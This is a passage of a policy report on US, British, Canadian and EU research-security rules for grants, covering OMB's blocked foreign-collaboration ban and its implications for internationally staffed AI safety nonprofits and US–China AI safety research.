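Large international projects would be the hardest to reconcile with the ban. Some physics collaborations have more than a thousand foreign partners, and Stand Up for Science argued in its comment to OMB that they are unlikely to reorganize to suit one country's grant rules. A single researcher from China could force federally funded Americans to leave a project, and the United States would lose access to its results and other benefits.

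Zhang reports that the ban could cut off grants to American scientists who work on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. It would not affect congressional funding for ITER, the international fusion project in France, but according to Donovan it would affect grants for related work on EAST, a Chinese fusion reactor, and JT-60SA, a joint Japanese and European one. The ban would clearly apply to work on EAST because the Chinese state runs it. Donovan's claim about JT-60SA holds only if the country definition is read broadly or another covered partner is involved.

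Agencies could grant exceptions for projects as prominent as CERN. Smaller projects might have more trouble getting one, because their scientists would have to persuade a university to ask for an exception and then wait for a senior official to consider it. Donovan expects universities to limit their own foreign involvement and seek approval only when they have no alternative. His prediction is plausible, given how few certifications NASA has made under the Wolf Amendment.

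Stand Up for Science also argued that the restrictions would "disqualify" grant-funded work from the fundamental research exclusion, which keeps most academic research outside US export controls. If the group is right, the laboratory might need an export license to show certain unpublished code to its own Chinese engineer, even on a project with no foreign partner. The Commerce and State Departments would also have many more license applications to process.

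This claim seems to go further than the export rules do, because a ban on spending money with certain partners does not stop anyone from publishing. But researchers can lose the exclusion by accepting national security restrictions, and OMB's condition might stop them from sharing unpublished results with a partner. Cautious universities could decide that this puts the exclusion in doubt. The Commerce Department could settle the question by stating that OMB's ban does not affect the exclusion.

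Two other changes would make it more expensive to share results. Recipients could charge the cost of attending a conference to an award only if the agency had expressly approved it in the award terms. They could charge publication fees only if a statute required publication or the agency approved the cost in advance. Scientists could still post papers online for free, so neither rule should by itself affect the fundamental research exclusion. But AI researchers present much of their work at conferences, often abroad, and when a team applies for a grant, it rarely knows which conferences will accept its papers.

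### The comment period

OMB set a 13 July deadline for public comments. According to Zhang, more than 300 organizations from science, research, policy and education asked it to extend the deadline to 27 August.

The request shows that many organizations took the proposed rewrite seriously. It does not show what they thought of the foreign-collaboration ban, because the rewrite also covers diversity programs, gender, abortion and political control of grants.

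### The block and what follows it

OMB planned to finish the rule by 1 October. Congress blocked it with a provision in a stopgap law, which funds the government temporarily when Congress has not passed its annual spending bills. The House had passed a stopgap without the provision. Senate appropriators added it in a bipartisan deal announced on 2 August, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

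The Senate passed its version by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August. At the end of the month, the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) and 104 other national organizations urged House leaders to block the rule as well (AIBS, *105 Organizations Urge House to Pass Continuing Resolution Blocking OMB Grant Rule*, 2026). The House agreed on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, and President Trump signed the law the next day. The law funds the government through 11 December and keeps OMB from completing the rewrite during that time (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026).

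These large majorities are weak evidence of what Congress thinks about foreign collaboration. Members were voting on whether to keep the government open, and the block covered the whole rewrite. The Congressional Research Service found that members who expressed concern about the proposal were particularly worried about review by political appointees. Some of them might support the foreign-collaboration ban if they could vote on it separately.

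The block also does not affect restrictions that agencies have adopted on their own authority. The Department of War can still apply its thirteen lists, and NIH can still refuse foreign subawards.

As of 7 December 2026, another stopgap was the most likely outcome after the 11th, though nobody outside the negotiations could be sure. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) said the White House had reportedly suggested funding the government through 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. *Appropriations Update* (Brumidi Group, 2026) reported that House Republicans had proposed the March date but that a dispute over the farm bill could complicate a deal. *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026) reported that negotiators had not reached an agreement over the weekend and that the Senate was due to hold a procedural vote that Monday evening.

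A new stopgap would not necessarily continue the block. According to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an undated appeal online in early December, none of the proposed funding bills contained language to block the rule. If Congress extends the September law by changing its end date, the block may continue along with the law's other terms, but a new law would probably have to include the block again.

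Even if the block expires, the ban won't take effect on 12 December. OMB would first have to consider the comments and publish a final rule together with the other agencies. OMB notes that such rules typically apply some time after publication, but that this delay is not required. The final rule could also narrow the ban, for example by naming the countries or exempting multilateral projects.

Congress could block the rule for longer through a full-year spending bill, or permanently through a separate law. Another delay could also postpone NSF's planned ban on work with listed institutions, because NSF has tied the ban's start to OMB's rule.

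## 2021 to 2026: research security in British, Canadian and European grants

OMB's proposal would apply one rule to every US federal grant. Britain leaves most decisions about foreign partners to the organization that receives the money. Canada refuses grants to teams with ties to listed institutions, but only in sensitive fields, including AI. The European Union mainly controls which organizations can join the projects it funds.

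### British universities check their own partners

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, changed its grant terms in 2021. According to UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation*, recipients must now carry out appropriate due diligence. In practice, this means finding out who a partner is, who funds it and what it might do with the research.

When an organization abroad does part of the work, the university must also follow UKRI's guidance on international due diligence, make sure the partner complies with the grant terms, and give details of the partner's spending if UKRI asks. UKRI (2022) expects universities to take a "risk-based approach", so lower-risk partners should need fewer checks. Universities must show evidence of their checks when UKRI reviews how they manage its money. UKRI may also use information from grant holders in its own risk assessments.

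Britain has no equivalent of the US lists of universities that a grant team must avoid. If a British university wanted to study language models with a Chinese university on the Pentagon's lists, UKRI's terms would not automatically prohibit the collaboration. The British university would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable and be able to explain its decision.

The UK government's Research Collaboration Advice Team has run an advisory service for universities since March 2022, according to the government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). An earlier government report on the team's work listed AI among six topics of key concern in high-risk collaborations. Universities had raised most of the detailed cases themselves. The team suggests ways to reduce the risk, but the university makes the decision.

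Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires certain international students and researchers to get government clearance before they start postgraduate study or research in fields that could contribute to weapons proliferation. Citizens of the United States, Canada, EU countries and several other allies are exempt, so ATAS depends on nationality, unlike most US grant rules. Clearance is a condition of coming to Britain to do the research, regardless of who funds the project.

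### The MI5 alert

A university can only judge the risks it knows about. On 30 September 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued a public alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it called a front for espionage. According to the Associated Press's *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute that MI5 brands* (2026), MI5 said that more than 100 academics with British links had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute. Some of the projects involved AI and cybersecurity.

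The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to university heads to make sure their staff ended all arrangements with the institute. Academics who ignore him risk prosecution as well as the loss of a grant. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime for someone to materially assist a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct would do so. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that, after such a public warning, anyone doing research with the institute's support ought to know about its links to Chinese intelligence.

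The alert is evidence that due diligence failed in some cases, but weaker evidence that a US-style list would have worked better, because a list helps only if researchers know whom they are dealing with. MI5 told academics to check whether the institute was the ultimate source of money behind their work with Chinese universities, which suggests that contracts did not always name it. Wonkhe notes that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that the original source of a foreign partner's money is very hard to trace.

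ATAS probably would not have caught these projects either, because it screens people who want to start research in Britain and does not examine who funds established academics. In *China General Technology Research Institute* (2026), an answer published by the UK Parliament, the government said on 26 October that it had no current plans to reform ATAS in response to the alert. It also repeated that universities are responsible for checking their own collaborations.

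Others think British universities are already too cautious. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) covered a September report in which academics criticised the heightened measures. The magazine's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026) reported that MPs complained in November that the research security system "lacks agility and speed" and that cautious universities were missing potentially valuable collaborations. The MPs' report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), recommends more resources for research security to stop sensitive technology and data from reaching China.

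These complaints are compatible with the MI5 alert. A university that can't get good advice quickly may drop a harmless partner and still miss a dangerous one, and more advisers could help with both problems.

### Grants from the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs its own grant programs. The first, in 2024, funded organizations based in Britain but let them work with partners abroad, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024). Later programs were more open, and the Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad, according to AISI's *Grants*.

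The largest program is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with other governments, companies and foundations. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them act as people intend. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AISI, 2025) states that the fund did not restrict applicants by nationality. Universities qualified if they could receive money from their own country's main research funder, and nonprofits if they were registered in their own country. Some funders also accepted applications from companies.

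The fifteen-person California laboratory could therefore have applied as a registered American nonprofit, without a British partner, and the funders would have paid it directly.

AISI checked every applicant's legal registration and finances, and used Spotlight, a government tool for vetting grant applicants. An application would fail if these checks pointed to financial instability, a risk of fraud or ineligibility. AISI did not list foreign ties among these grounds or exclude any country. But applicants had to name their key collaborators and their affiliations, so AISI would normally have known about a partner in China. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI also reserves the right to remove applications that fail its due diligence requirements, and lets each funder apply its own criteria. An applicant with a Chinese partner might therefore be refused on security grounds,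 with no published rule to check beforehand.

Successful applicants sign a grant agreement. The standard version comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, which funded AISI when the project began. It has no clause on researchers' nationality or foreign affiliations, but several other terms matter for security:

- The recipient is responsible for any partners it pays, and must recover money from them if the department asks for it back.
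- The recipient must follow the export control laws of the countries where it is registered and operates. It must also try to keep the money from anyone associated with terrorism, including those on five British, EU, UN and World Bank lists.
- The recipient must tell the department about any other funding for the project before accepting it, and the department can refuse to allow it.
- If the recipient merges or gets a new majority owner, and the department reasonably thinks this raises national security concerns, it can suspend or end the grant or demand repayment.

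The clause on other funding gives the department considerable control. If a Chinese company offered the laboratory £50,000 to extend its project, the department could assess the company and block the funding. NSF's planned ban would block it only if the company was on one of its lists.

Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, without having to show that the other was at fault. The department could therefore leave a project over a security concern it couldn't prove. Recipients funded by another coalition member may have to sign a different agreement.

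AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The awards went to projects in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

AISI's announcement does not give the number of applications that failed due diligence. The drop from 42 countries to eight is poor evidence of security screening, because there were so few awards that many countries would have won nothing anyway. AISI initially planned another round for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

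### Canada combines two lists

Canada's rule, the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC), is closer to the American bans. It took effect on 1 May 2024 and covers grants from the three federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research facilities.

STRAC blocks a grant only if the project aims to advance a sensitive technology and a member of the research team is affiliated with a listed institution or receives money or in-kind support from one. CTV News' *Canada's new research security rules target institutions in China, Iran, Russia* reports that the government named 11 sensitive areas, including AI and big data. According to UBC's *New Federal Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2024), the listed institutions are those that pose the highest risk to Canada because of direct or indirect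 connections with military, national defence or state security bodies.

In Canada, an honorary post at a listed Chinese university would bar a computer scientist from a federal grant to develop a new language model, but would not bar a historian from one for work on medieval trade. NSF's planned policy would disqualify both if they were senior/key personnel, because it applies to every field.

How the rule applies to AI safety research depends largely on the meaning of "advance". A survey of whether patients trust medical chatbots is about AI but probably doesn't advance it. A new training method that makes models less deceptive probably advances the field, even if its inventors consider it a safety measure, because it also improves machine learning. Researchers with a named role on an application have to attest that they comply, so they need to decide whether their project would advance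 AI before they apply.

The policy covers the people who work on the grant. A Canadian professor could apparently write a separate paper with someone at a listed university if the grant did not support it and she received no money or other help from that university. The Government of Canada warns that unlisted institutions may also pose risks, and encourages universities to check all their partnerships. Other security guidelines, for research partnerships, use the same list of technologies, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies*.

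STRAC covers four funders, so it does not automatically apply to all Canadian money for AI safety. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and CIFAR, a research organization that also runs grants for the institute, both support the Alignment Project, but neither is among the four. A university with an Alignment Project grant from either one would need to check that funder's agreement, which may or may not contain similar terms.

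The ministers who announced STRAC in January 2024 also released a progress report on the older partnership guidelines, listed in the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne, Minister Holland and Minister LeBlanc* (2024). The report came too early to evaluate STRAC. Even a published refusal rate for STRAC would probably understate its effect, because teams must attest to their compliance. Before applying, a team will usually drop a disqualified member, or the member will give up the disqualifying post.

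### The European Union

In May 2024 the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security. It asked governments to set up advice services for universities, and asked funders to have applicants assess security risks before a project starts. The Council wanted the rules to cover risks from any country and to respect universities' autonomy, so its approach resembles the British one.

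The EU's research program, Horizon Europe, has firmer limits. Since 2023, the European Commission has barred organizations established in China from "innovation actions", which are projects close to a marketable product. The 2023–24 rules still let them join many ordinary research projects, usually at their own expense. The Commission can also close a call for proposals to outsiders to protect the EU's strategic interests or security, so a team planning an AI project with a Chinese partner has to check both the current program rules and the individual call.

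### How the four compare

| Question | United States | Britain | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List or case-by-case judgment? | Both, with a growing role for lists | Mostly judgment | A list of institutions, for sensitive fields only | Eligibility rules by country, plus judgment |
| What does the rule look at? | Researchers' ties and partner institutions | Partner institutions; ATAS looks at the individual, including nationality | Team members' affiliations and support | Mainly where an organization is established and who controls it |
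| Who decides? | The funding agency | The university for UKRI grants, AISI and its partners for theirs, and the government for ATAS | The government writes the lists, researchers attest, and the funder applies the policy | The Commission for its own grants; national funders and universities for others |
| Can a foreign organization get money directly? | Sometimes, for example through NIH's linked awards | Usually not from UKRI; yes from the Alignment Project | Usually not from the federal councils | Yes in countries associated with Horizon Europe, including Britain and Canada for many calls; otherwise only in some cases |

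Suppose a team wants to develop a training method that makes models less deceptive, and one of its lead researchers has an unpaid visiting post at a Chinese university that is on both the American and Canadian lists. Under NSF's planned ban, she would have to give up the post or leave the project. The same would apply in Canada if the project counts as advancing AI. With a UKRI grant, her university would have to assess the risk and could let her keep the post. AISI's published terms would not disqualify her, though AISI could ask about the post and turn the team down. Eligibility for an EU grant would depend first on where her main employer is established, and a university in Manchester would normally qualify despite her post in China.

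## What the rules mean for AI safety organizations with international staff

AI safety nonprofits rarely write publicly about the security terms of their grants, and the clearest cases of internationally staffed groups with government money are British-funded. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs *Safeguarded AI*, a program that tries to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI. Its grantees include Topos Research UK and the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli nonprofit.

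Topos Research UK is the British branch of the Topos Institute, a mathematics nonprofit in Berkeley. ARIA provides most of the branch's money, according to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a blog post by a former teacher of the institute's head. This structure means the British work doesn't depend on an American grant. Topos may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to research security, since a British branch is a natural recipient for British money.

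It is harder to find an AI safety nonprofit that has described its experience with the security terms of a US federal grant. The closest thing to a public position comes from FAR.AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, which writes in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may still withhold results to prevent clear safety harms, such as revealing an unfixed vulnerability.

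FAR.AI's policy is mainly about consulting for AI companies, so applying it to government grants is an inference. If FAR.AI treated a government funder the same way, it would refuse any clause that let the funder block a paper. Refusing such clauses would help keep its work within the fundamental research exclusion from export controls.

### A Berkeley nonprofit with people in London

Suppose a nonprofit in Berkeley has 20 researchers of nine nationalities, and three of the researchers work from London. A separately registered British charity shares its name and research agenda. The nonprofit also runs a privately funded fellowship open to Chinese citizens. It wants a two-year, $400,000 NSF award to study how to detect deception in language models.

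The rules now in force allow most of what an AI safety organization with international staff is likely to want to do. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposed rule that Congress has blocked until 11 December, would make several of those activities harder.

#### Non-citizens on the award

NSF's ordinary research grants can pay staff of any nationality who may legally work in the United States. Senior/key personnel have to complete the disclosure forms, training and talent program certification whatever their nationality. Some NSF training programs are stricter. For example, its graduate research fellowships are only for US citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

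OMB's proposed ban on foreign collaborations would not change this, because it depends on the countries and organizations involved, not on an employee's citizenship. But the proposal would require the nonprofit to use E-Verify, a Department of Homeland Security system that checks whether someone may work in the United States. The requirement would cover employees and contractors who are hired in the country or work there under a federal award. To justify it, OMB says that federal contractors have used the system for more than 15 years.

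E-Verify checks permission to work, so a Chinese citizen with the right visa should pass. If the final result does not confirm someone's permission, the nonprofit would have to give NSF the case number and confirm that it had taken appropriate action, or it could lose the award. According to the law firm Brownstein's *"Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance" Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), it is unclear whether the requirement would apply to visiting scholars and trainees supported by stipends. This group could include the nonprofit's fellows if they helped with the NSF project.

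#### Work done from London

The three London researchers can work on the award under the current rules. They are employees of an American organization, so no money goes to a foreign one. The proposal should state where they work, and NSF may ask why part of the project must be done abroad.

How the rules apply to overseas staff depends on who employs them. Small organizations sometimes put overseas staff on a local partner's payroll to avoid setting up their own. If a British charity legally employs three researchers, paying for their time means paying a foreign organization, even if they report to a manager in Berkeley.

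Under OMB's proposal, the London work would have to pass the "domestic-first" test in either case, because the test covers work abroad as well as work by foreign organizations. If a researcher moved to London for family reasons, the researcher's excellence would be a reason to fund them but wouldn't justify funding work in London. The nonprofit would have a better case if the London team had access to data or test facilities unavailable in California.

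OMB sets no minimum amount of work abroad, so an employee who keeps working on the project during a month in London might raise the same question. The safest option would be to staff the NSF project entirely from Berkeley and pay the London team with private money.

#### Paying the sister charity

Suppose the nonprofit wants to pay the charity $60,000 to design and run some of the tests. The payment would be a subaward even if the two organizations share a name or some board members, because the charity would carry out part of the research. NSF allows foreign subawards but, in its 2024 proposal guide, asks applicants to explain why the foreign organization needs NSF's money and what it can offer that isn't readily available in the United States.

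OMB's proposal would still allow the subaward, subject to the same test as the London work. It would also change how the two organizations deal with each other:

- The nonprofit could not treat the payment as an internal transfer. Sister organizations that casually cover each other's bills would need a proper subaward or contract whenever federal money was involved.
- The nonprofit could no longer agree on a fixed price, which the current rules allow for subawards of up to $500,000 with the agency's approval.
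- The nonprofit would have to confirm in its performance reports that it had reported the subaward to the government. A failure to report could be grounds for ending the award.
- The nonprofit would have to ensure that the charity did nothing that could significantly damage the reputation of the nonprofit, NSF or the federal government.

The last requirement could be awkward for an AI safety group. If the charity used only its own donations to campaign in Britain against American AI policy, someone could still complain that it was damaging the US government's reputation. The nonprofit would then have to decide whether the complaint had merit and, if it did, consult NSF about ending the subaward. NSF could order the nonprofit to end the subaward or could end the whole award itself. Brownstein points out that OMB doesn't define significant damage or give examples. NSF might never use the power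 against ordinary policy criticism, but a cautious charity could decide to limit its criticism anyway.

#### A fellow from a listed university

One of the fellows is a lecturer at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. He is spending a sabbatical year in Berkeley on a stipend from a private donor.

The researcher could still join the NSF project until NSF's planned ban on working with listed institutions ("restricted entities") takes effect, though the nonprofit should ask NSF first. Once the ban applies, he could not be one of the senior/key personnel, because he holds a post at a restricted entity. A junior role would not avoid the ban, because the senior/key personnel may not collaborate on the funded research with a restricted entity's employees.

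He could still work on a separate, privately funded project, or join the NSF project after resigning from Harbin. His citizenship doesn't affect any of this.

OMB's proposal is less clear about him. His university would be a covered entity because the Chinese state controls it, but the proposal does not mention employees. If he came on his own initiative, the nonprofit could argue that it was working with him and not with Harbin. That argument would be harder to make if Harbin kept paying his salary or signed an agreement about the visit. Even if he worked only on private projects, he would share an office with people on the NSF award, which raises the proposal's overhead problem.

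If the nonprofit rejected Chinese applicants to avoid the issue, it would exclude many people whom the rules allow, and it could be breaking the law. Federal law forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by national origin, although some fellows may not count as employees. The nonprofit would do better to ask every applicant the same questions about current posts and outside support, and then decide which projects each fellow can join.

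#### An application by the charity

The charity has little chance of getting its own NSF grant. NSF rarely funds foreign organizations directly and generally expects each side of an international project to get funding from its own country. OMB would turn this practice into a government-wide rule for research and development, so a grant to the charity would require express authority from Congress or a special finding by a political appointee.

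A better plan is for NSF to fund the Berkeley half and a British funder the London half. ARIA's support for Topos shows that a branch like this could realistically get British funding, though the AI Security Institute's largest grant program is now closed to applications.

Splitting the money would avoid the subaward, but the two halves would still be one collaboration. If the charity assigned a Harbin employee to its half, NSF's planned ban could prevent the Berkeley team from working with that person. The two organizations should therefore agree on who will take part before either applies.

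### Where nationality does matter

The Berkeley nonprofit has to consider nationality mainly because of laws that apply with or without a grant, such as export controls. If an AI company lends it controlled technology, whether the nonprofit can share that technology with a team member may depend on the person's nationality, though U.S. permanent residents are exempt. Sending the technology to London is an ordinary export to Britain, and showing it to a Chinese colleague there can count as a further release to China.

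The nonprofit has to answer this question even before it has a federal award. When it petitions for an H-1B or O-1A visa, two common routes for researchers, it must certify whether the worker will need an export license for the technology involved. The answer will usually be no for a team that publishes its work and uses public models.

Classified work is more restrictive, because the government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens. Some unclassified projects are also open only to citizens, permanent residents and a few protected groups. If the nonprofit accepted such a project, for example on AI-enabled cyberattacks, it might have to keep the details from half its staff. This would be difficult for a small team that normally discusses everything together.

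Visas matter most for the fellowship. A May 2020 proclamation by President Trump suspends entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support China's strategy of combining civilian and military technology. The lecturer from Harbin could therefore be refused a visa even if the nonprofit had no federal money. The rule depends on both nationality and affiliation, so it would not affect an American or a Canadian with the same job.

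#### The reported limit at NIST

Nationality can also determine who may work inside a government laboratory. NIST, the federal standards agency, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main center for AI standards and testing. In February 2026, several researchers told Physics Today that NIST was about to limit non-citizens to three years at the agency, including time already served (*NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*, 2026). They said the director of one NIST laboratory had confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February.

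Reviews were to start in late March with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A second group of countries would follow in the fall, and NIST would review people from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain by the end of the year. NIST scientists understood that the limit would apply even to permanent residents, so it would affect many people whom grant rules and deemed-export rules do not cover.

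The scientists had seen nothing in writing, though some visitors' end dates had moved forward in NIST's databases. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) told the agency in a 19 February letter to stop until Congress could consider whether the changes were necessary. A NIST physicist quoted in Physics Today said senior managers told scientists on 24 February that the decisions were not final. The reports establish that NIST was preparing a limit, but not what the final limit would be.

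NIST later said the policy was meant to safeguard US science, Boulder Reporting Lab reported. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman from Georgia, argued for limits at a hearing covered in the outlet's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026). He said the United States risked "educating our competitors" by training scientists who then went home to China. This is a reasonable worry, but a time limit is a strange response to it. Researchers in Boulder said many of their international colleagues stay in the country long term, and the limit would push out some who wanted to stay.

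A three-year limit would not stop a Canadian employee of the Berkeley nonprofit from spending six months at the AI center, unless the employee had already spent years at NIST. It would be a bigger problem for a doctoral student, since a PhD often takes five years or more. The nonprofit should ask NIST for its current rule before planning a project that depends on a non-citizen's access.

### What compliance costs

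The nonprofit is too small to need a full research security program, so its compliance work is mainly the forms, training and certifications. The table below uses the government's estimate of two hours per disclosure form and allows an hour for the condensed training. The other figures are rough assumptions for an organization that submits one proposal a year with five senior/key personnel.

| Task | How the hours add up | First year | Later years |
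|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure forms | 5 people × 2 forms × 2 hours | 20 | 20 |
| Research security training | 5 people × 1 hour | 5 | 5 |
| Collecting foreign contracts and support agreements | 5 people × 2 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Checking partners against the lists | 30 institutions × 10 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Writing procedures and briefing staff | One administrator, one week | 40 | – |
| Total hours | | 80 | 40 |

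If an hour of staff time costs $100, the first year comes to $8,000 and each later year to $4,000. Ten hours of legal advice at $500 an hour would add $5,000 at the start. Over the two-year award, the nonprofit would spend about $17,000.

That is a little over 4% of the $400,000. If the nonprofit charges the flat 15% overhead rate, the award includes about $52,000 for overhead, and research security would take about a third of it. A university would spread the cost of its procedures and legal advice over hundreds of awards. The nonprofit would also repeat some of the work for every proposal that failed.

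OMB's proposal could roughly double the yearly 40 hours. Brownstein expects that research institutions would have to check the institutional background of every collaborator and subrecipient. If finding out who controls a partner takes an hour, checking 30 partners would take 30 hours. The nonprofit would also have to write a short justification for each payment request and run the E-Verify checks.

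The Office of Management and Budget does not expect the rule to have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small organizations. That may be right for a typical small recipient with no foreign partners, but this nonprofit has a London team, a sister charity and a fellowship. The office also argues that the rule contains no new requirement to collect information, which is hard to reconcile with the payment justifications and the reports on failed E-Verify checks.

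### Do the rules push nonprofits toward private donors?

A small nonprofit is likely to get little federal money. If the Berkeley nonprofit has a yearly budget of $6 million, the NSF award of $200,000 a year would cover about 3% of it. In return, the nonprofit would have to vet its partners, restrict who could join the project and accept possible liability for false certifications. A director who could raise the money from donors instead could reasonably decide that the award wasn't worth these obligations.

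Some AI safety groups have such donors. FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It cited resilience and research independence as benefits of having diverse funders, and it wanted to keep working with government agencies. The announcement is good evidence that a Berkeley nonprofit can grow on this kind of support, but it is not evidence that research security rules drove FAR.AI away from federal grants.

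Others could reply that $17,000, the estimated cost of two years of research security compliance, is small compared with the other drawbacks of federal money. Proposals take a long time to write and often fail, and the agency can already end an award that no longer fits its priorities if the award terms allow it. OMB's proposal would make awards even less secure. Agencies could suspend work for up to 90 days, and they would have to offer a hearing or an appeal after ending an award only if they accused the recipient of breaking the rules. For the Berkeley nonprofit, a 90-day suspension would interrupt about $50,000 of funding, almost three times the estimated compliance cost.

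The second view seems right about the paperwork. Forty hours a year is a nuisance but unlikely to decide whether a 20-person organization applies. The restrictions on people and partners are more likely to matter, because the nonprofit can't satisfy them by working longer hours. If it regards the sister charity and the fellowship as central to its mission, it may turn down the award rather than reorganize for a grant worth 3% of its budget. A nonprofit with all its staff in one American city and no foreign partners would have much less reason to refuse.

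The Berkeley nonprofit would still be subject to export controls and visa rules if it used private money, and donors can impose their own conditions. Some groups have no large donor, but they could work as a subrecipient of an American university that already has a research security office. The university would handle much of the screening, but the award's terms would generally still apply to the group, and the university might be even more cautious than NSF about the fellow from Harbin.

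## What the rules mean for AI safety research with China

Private money funds most cooperation on AI safety between American and Chinese researchers, so many of their meetings and joint statements fall outside the rules on federal grants. Joint scientific papers are more likely to fall under them, because many of the American authors work at universities that depend on federal research money.

### The cooperation that exists

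The most durable channel is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began in October 2019, and participants have met twelve times, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund it. Its main product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security.

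The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, a US-based organization, has convened five since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including that it should not copy itself autonomously. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed the risk that AI systems will deceive people.

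Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, connects AI safety researchers in China with those abroad. It has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and hosted the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025.

The China Focus essay says private philanthropy funds the American side of these unofficial talks, and it mentions no federal money. But it does not say which donors support the International Dialogues or Concordia AI. It is also a contest entry by a recent graduate who has worked at several Chinese institutes, so it is fairly weak evidence about funding.

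China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. It has the government's support, although the exact relationship is unclear. It does not seem to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year. An American who wants to do experiments with CnAISDA therefore has to work with one of its members, and which rules apply depends on whether that member is on a list.

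#### Joint papers

Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most of the research had no foreign co-authors (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The study does not break the papers down by funder, so it is unclear how many relied on federal grants. The number could be substantial, since NSF alone provides about a quarter of the government money for basic research at American universities, according to 胡.

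US–China collaboration in AI as a whole has declined. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications and found that it peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. Hu (胡) cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, which found that joint papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024. Neither finding is specific to AI safety.

The share of joint papers can fall even if scientists aren't avoiding each other, because China now publishes much more on its own. In 2025, authors based in China led 40% of the articles from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher, double the 2020 figure. But some scientists are avoiding each other. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

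### Which Chinese institutions are listed

The Pentagon's Section 1286 list of foreign academic institutions now covers more of China's AI research. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, published in July 2026, includes Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University for the first time. NSF's planned ban uses this list, the Entity List and the Section 1260H list, among others.

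| Institution | Role in AI safety | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Several leading figures in CnAISDA work there | Not on the Section 1286 list as a whole university, July 2026 |
| Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Brookings' partner in the dialogue | On the Section 1286 list by June 2025 |
| Peking University | Research on aligning AI with human intentions | Not on the Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
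| Shanghai AI Laboratory | CnAISDA member that tests models for safety | Not on the Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | CnAISDA member that tests models for safety | On the Entity List by June 2025; not on the Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Employs Zeng Yi, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks | Unclear, July 2026 |
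| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | CnAISDA member that tests models for safety | Not on the Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
| Fudan University | Hosted a workshop with the Safe AI Forum in March 2026 | Added to the Section 1286 list in July 2026 |
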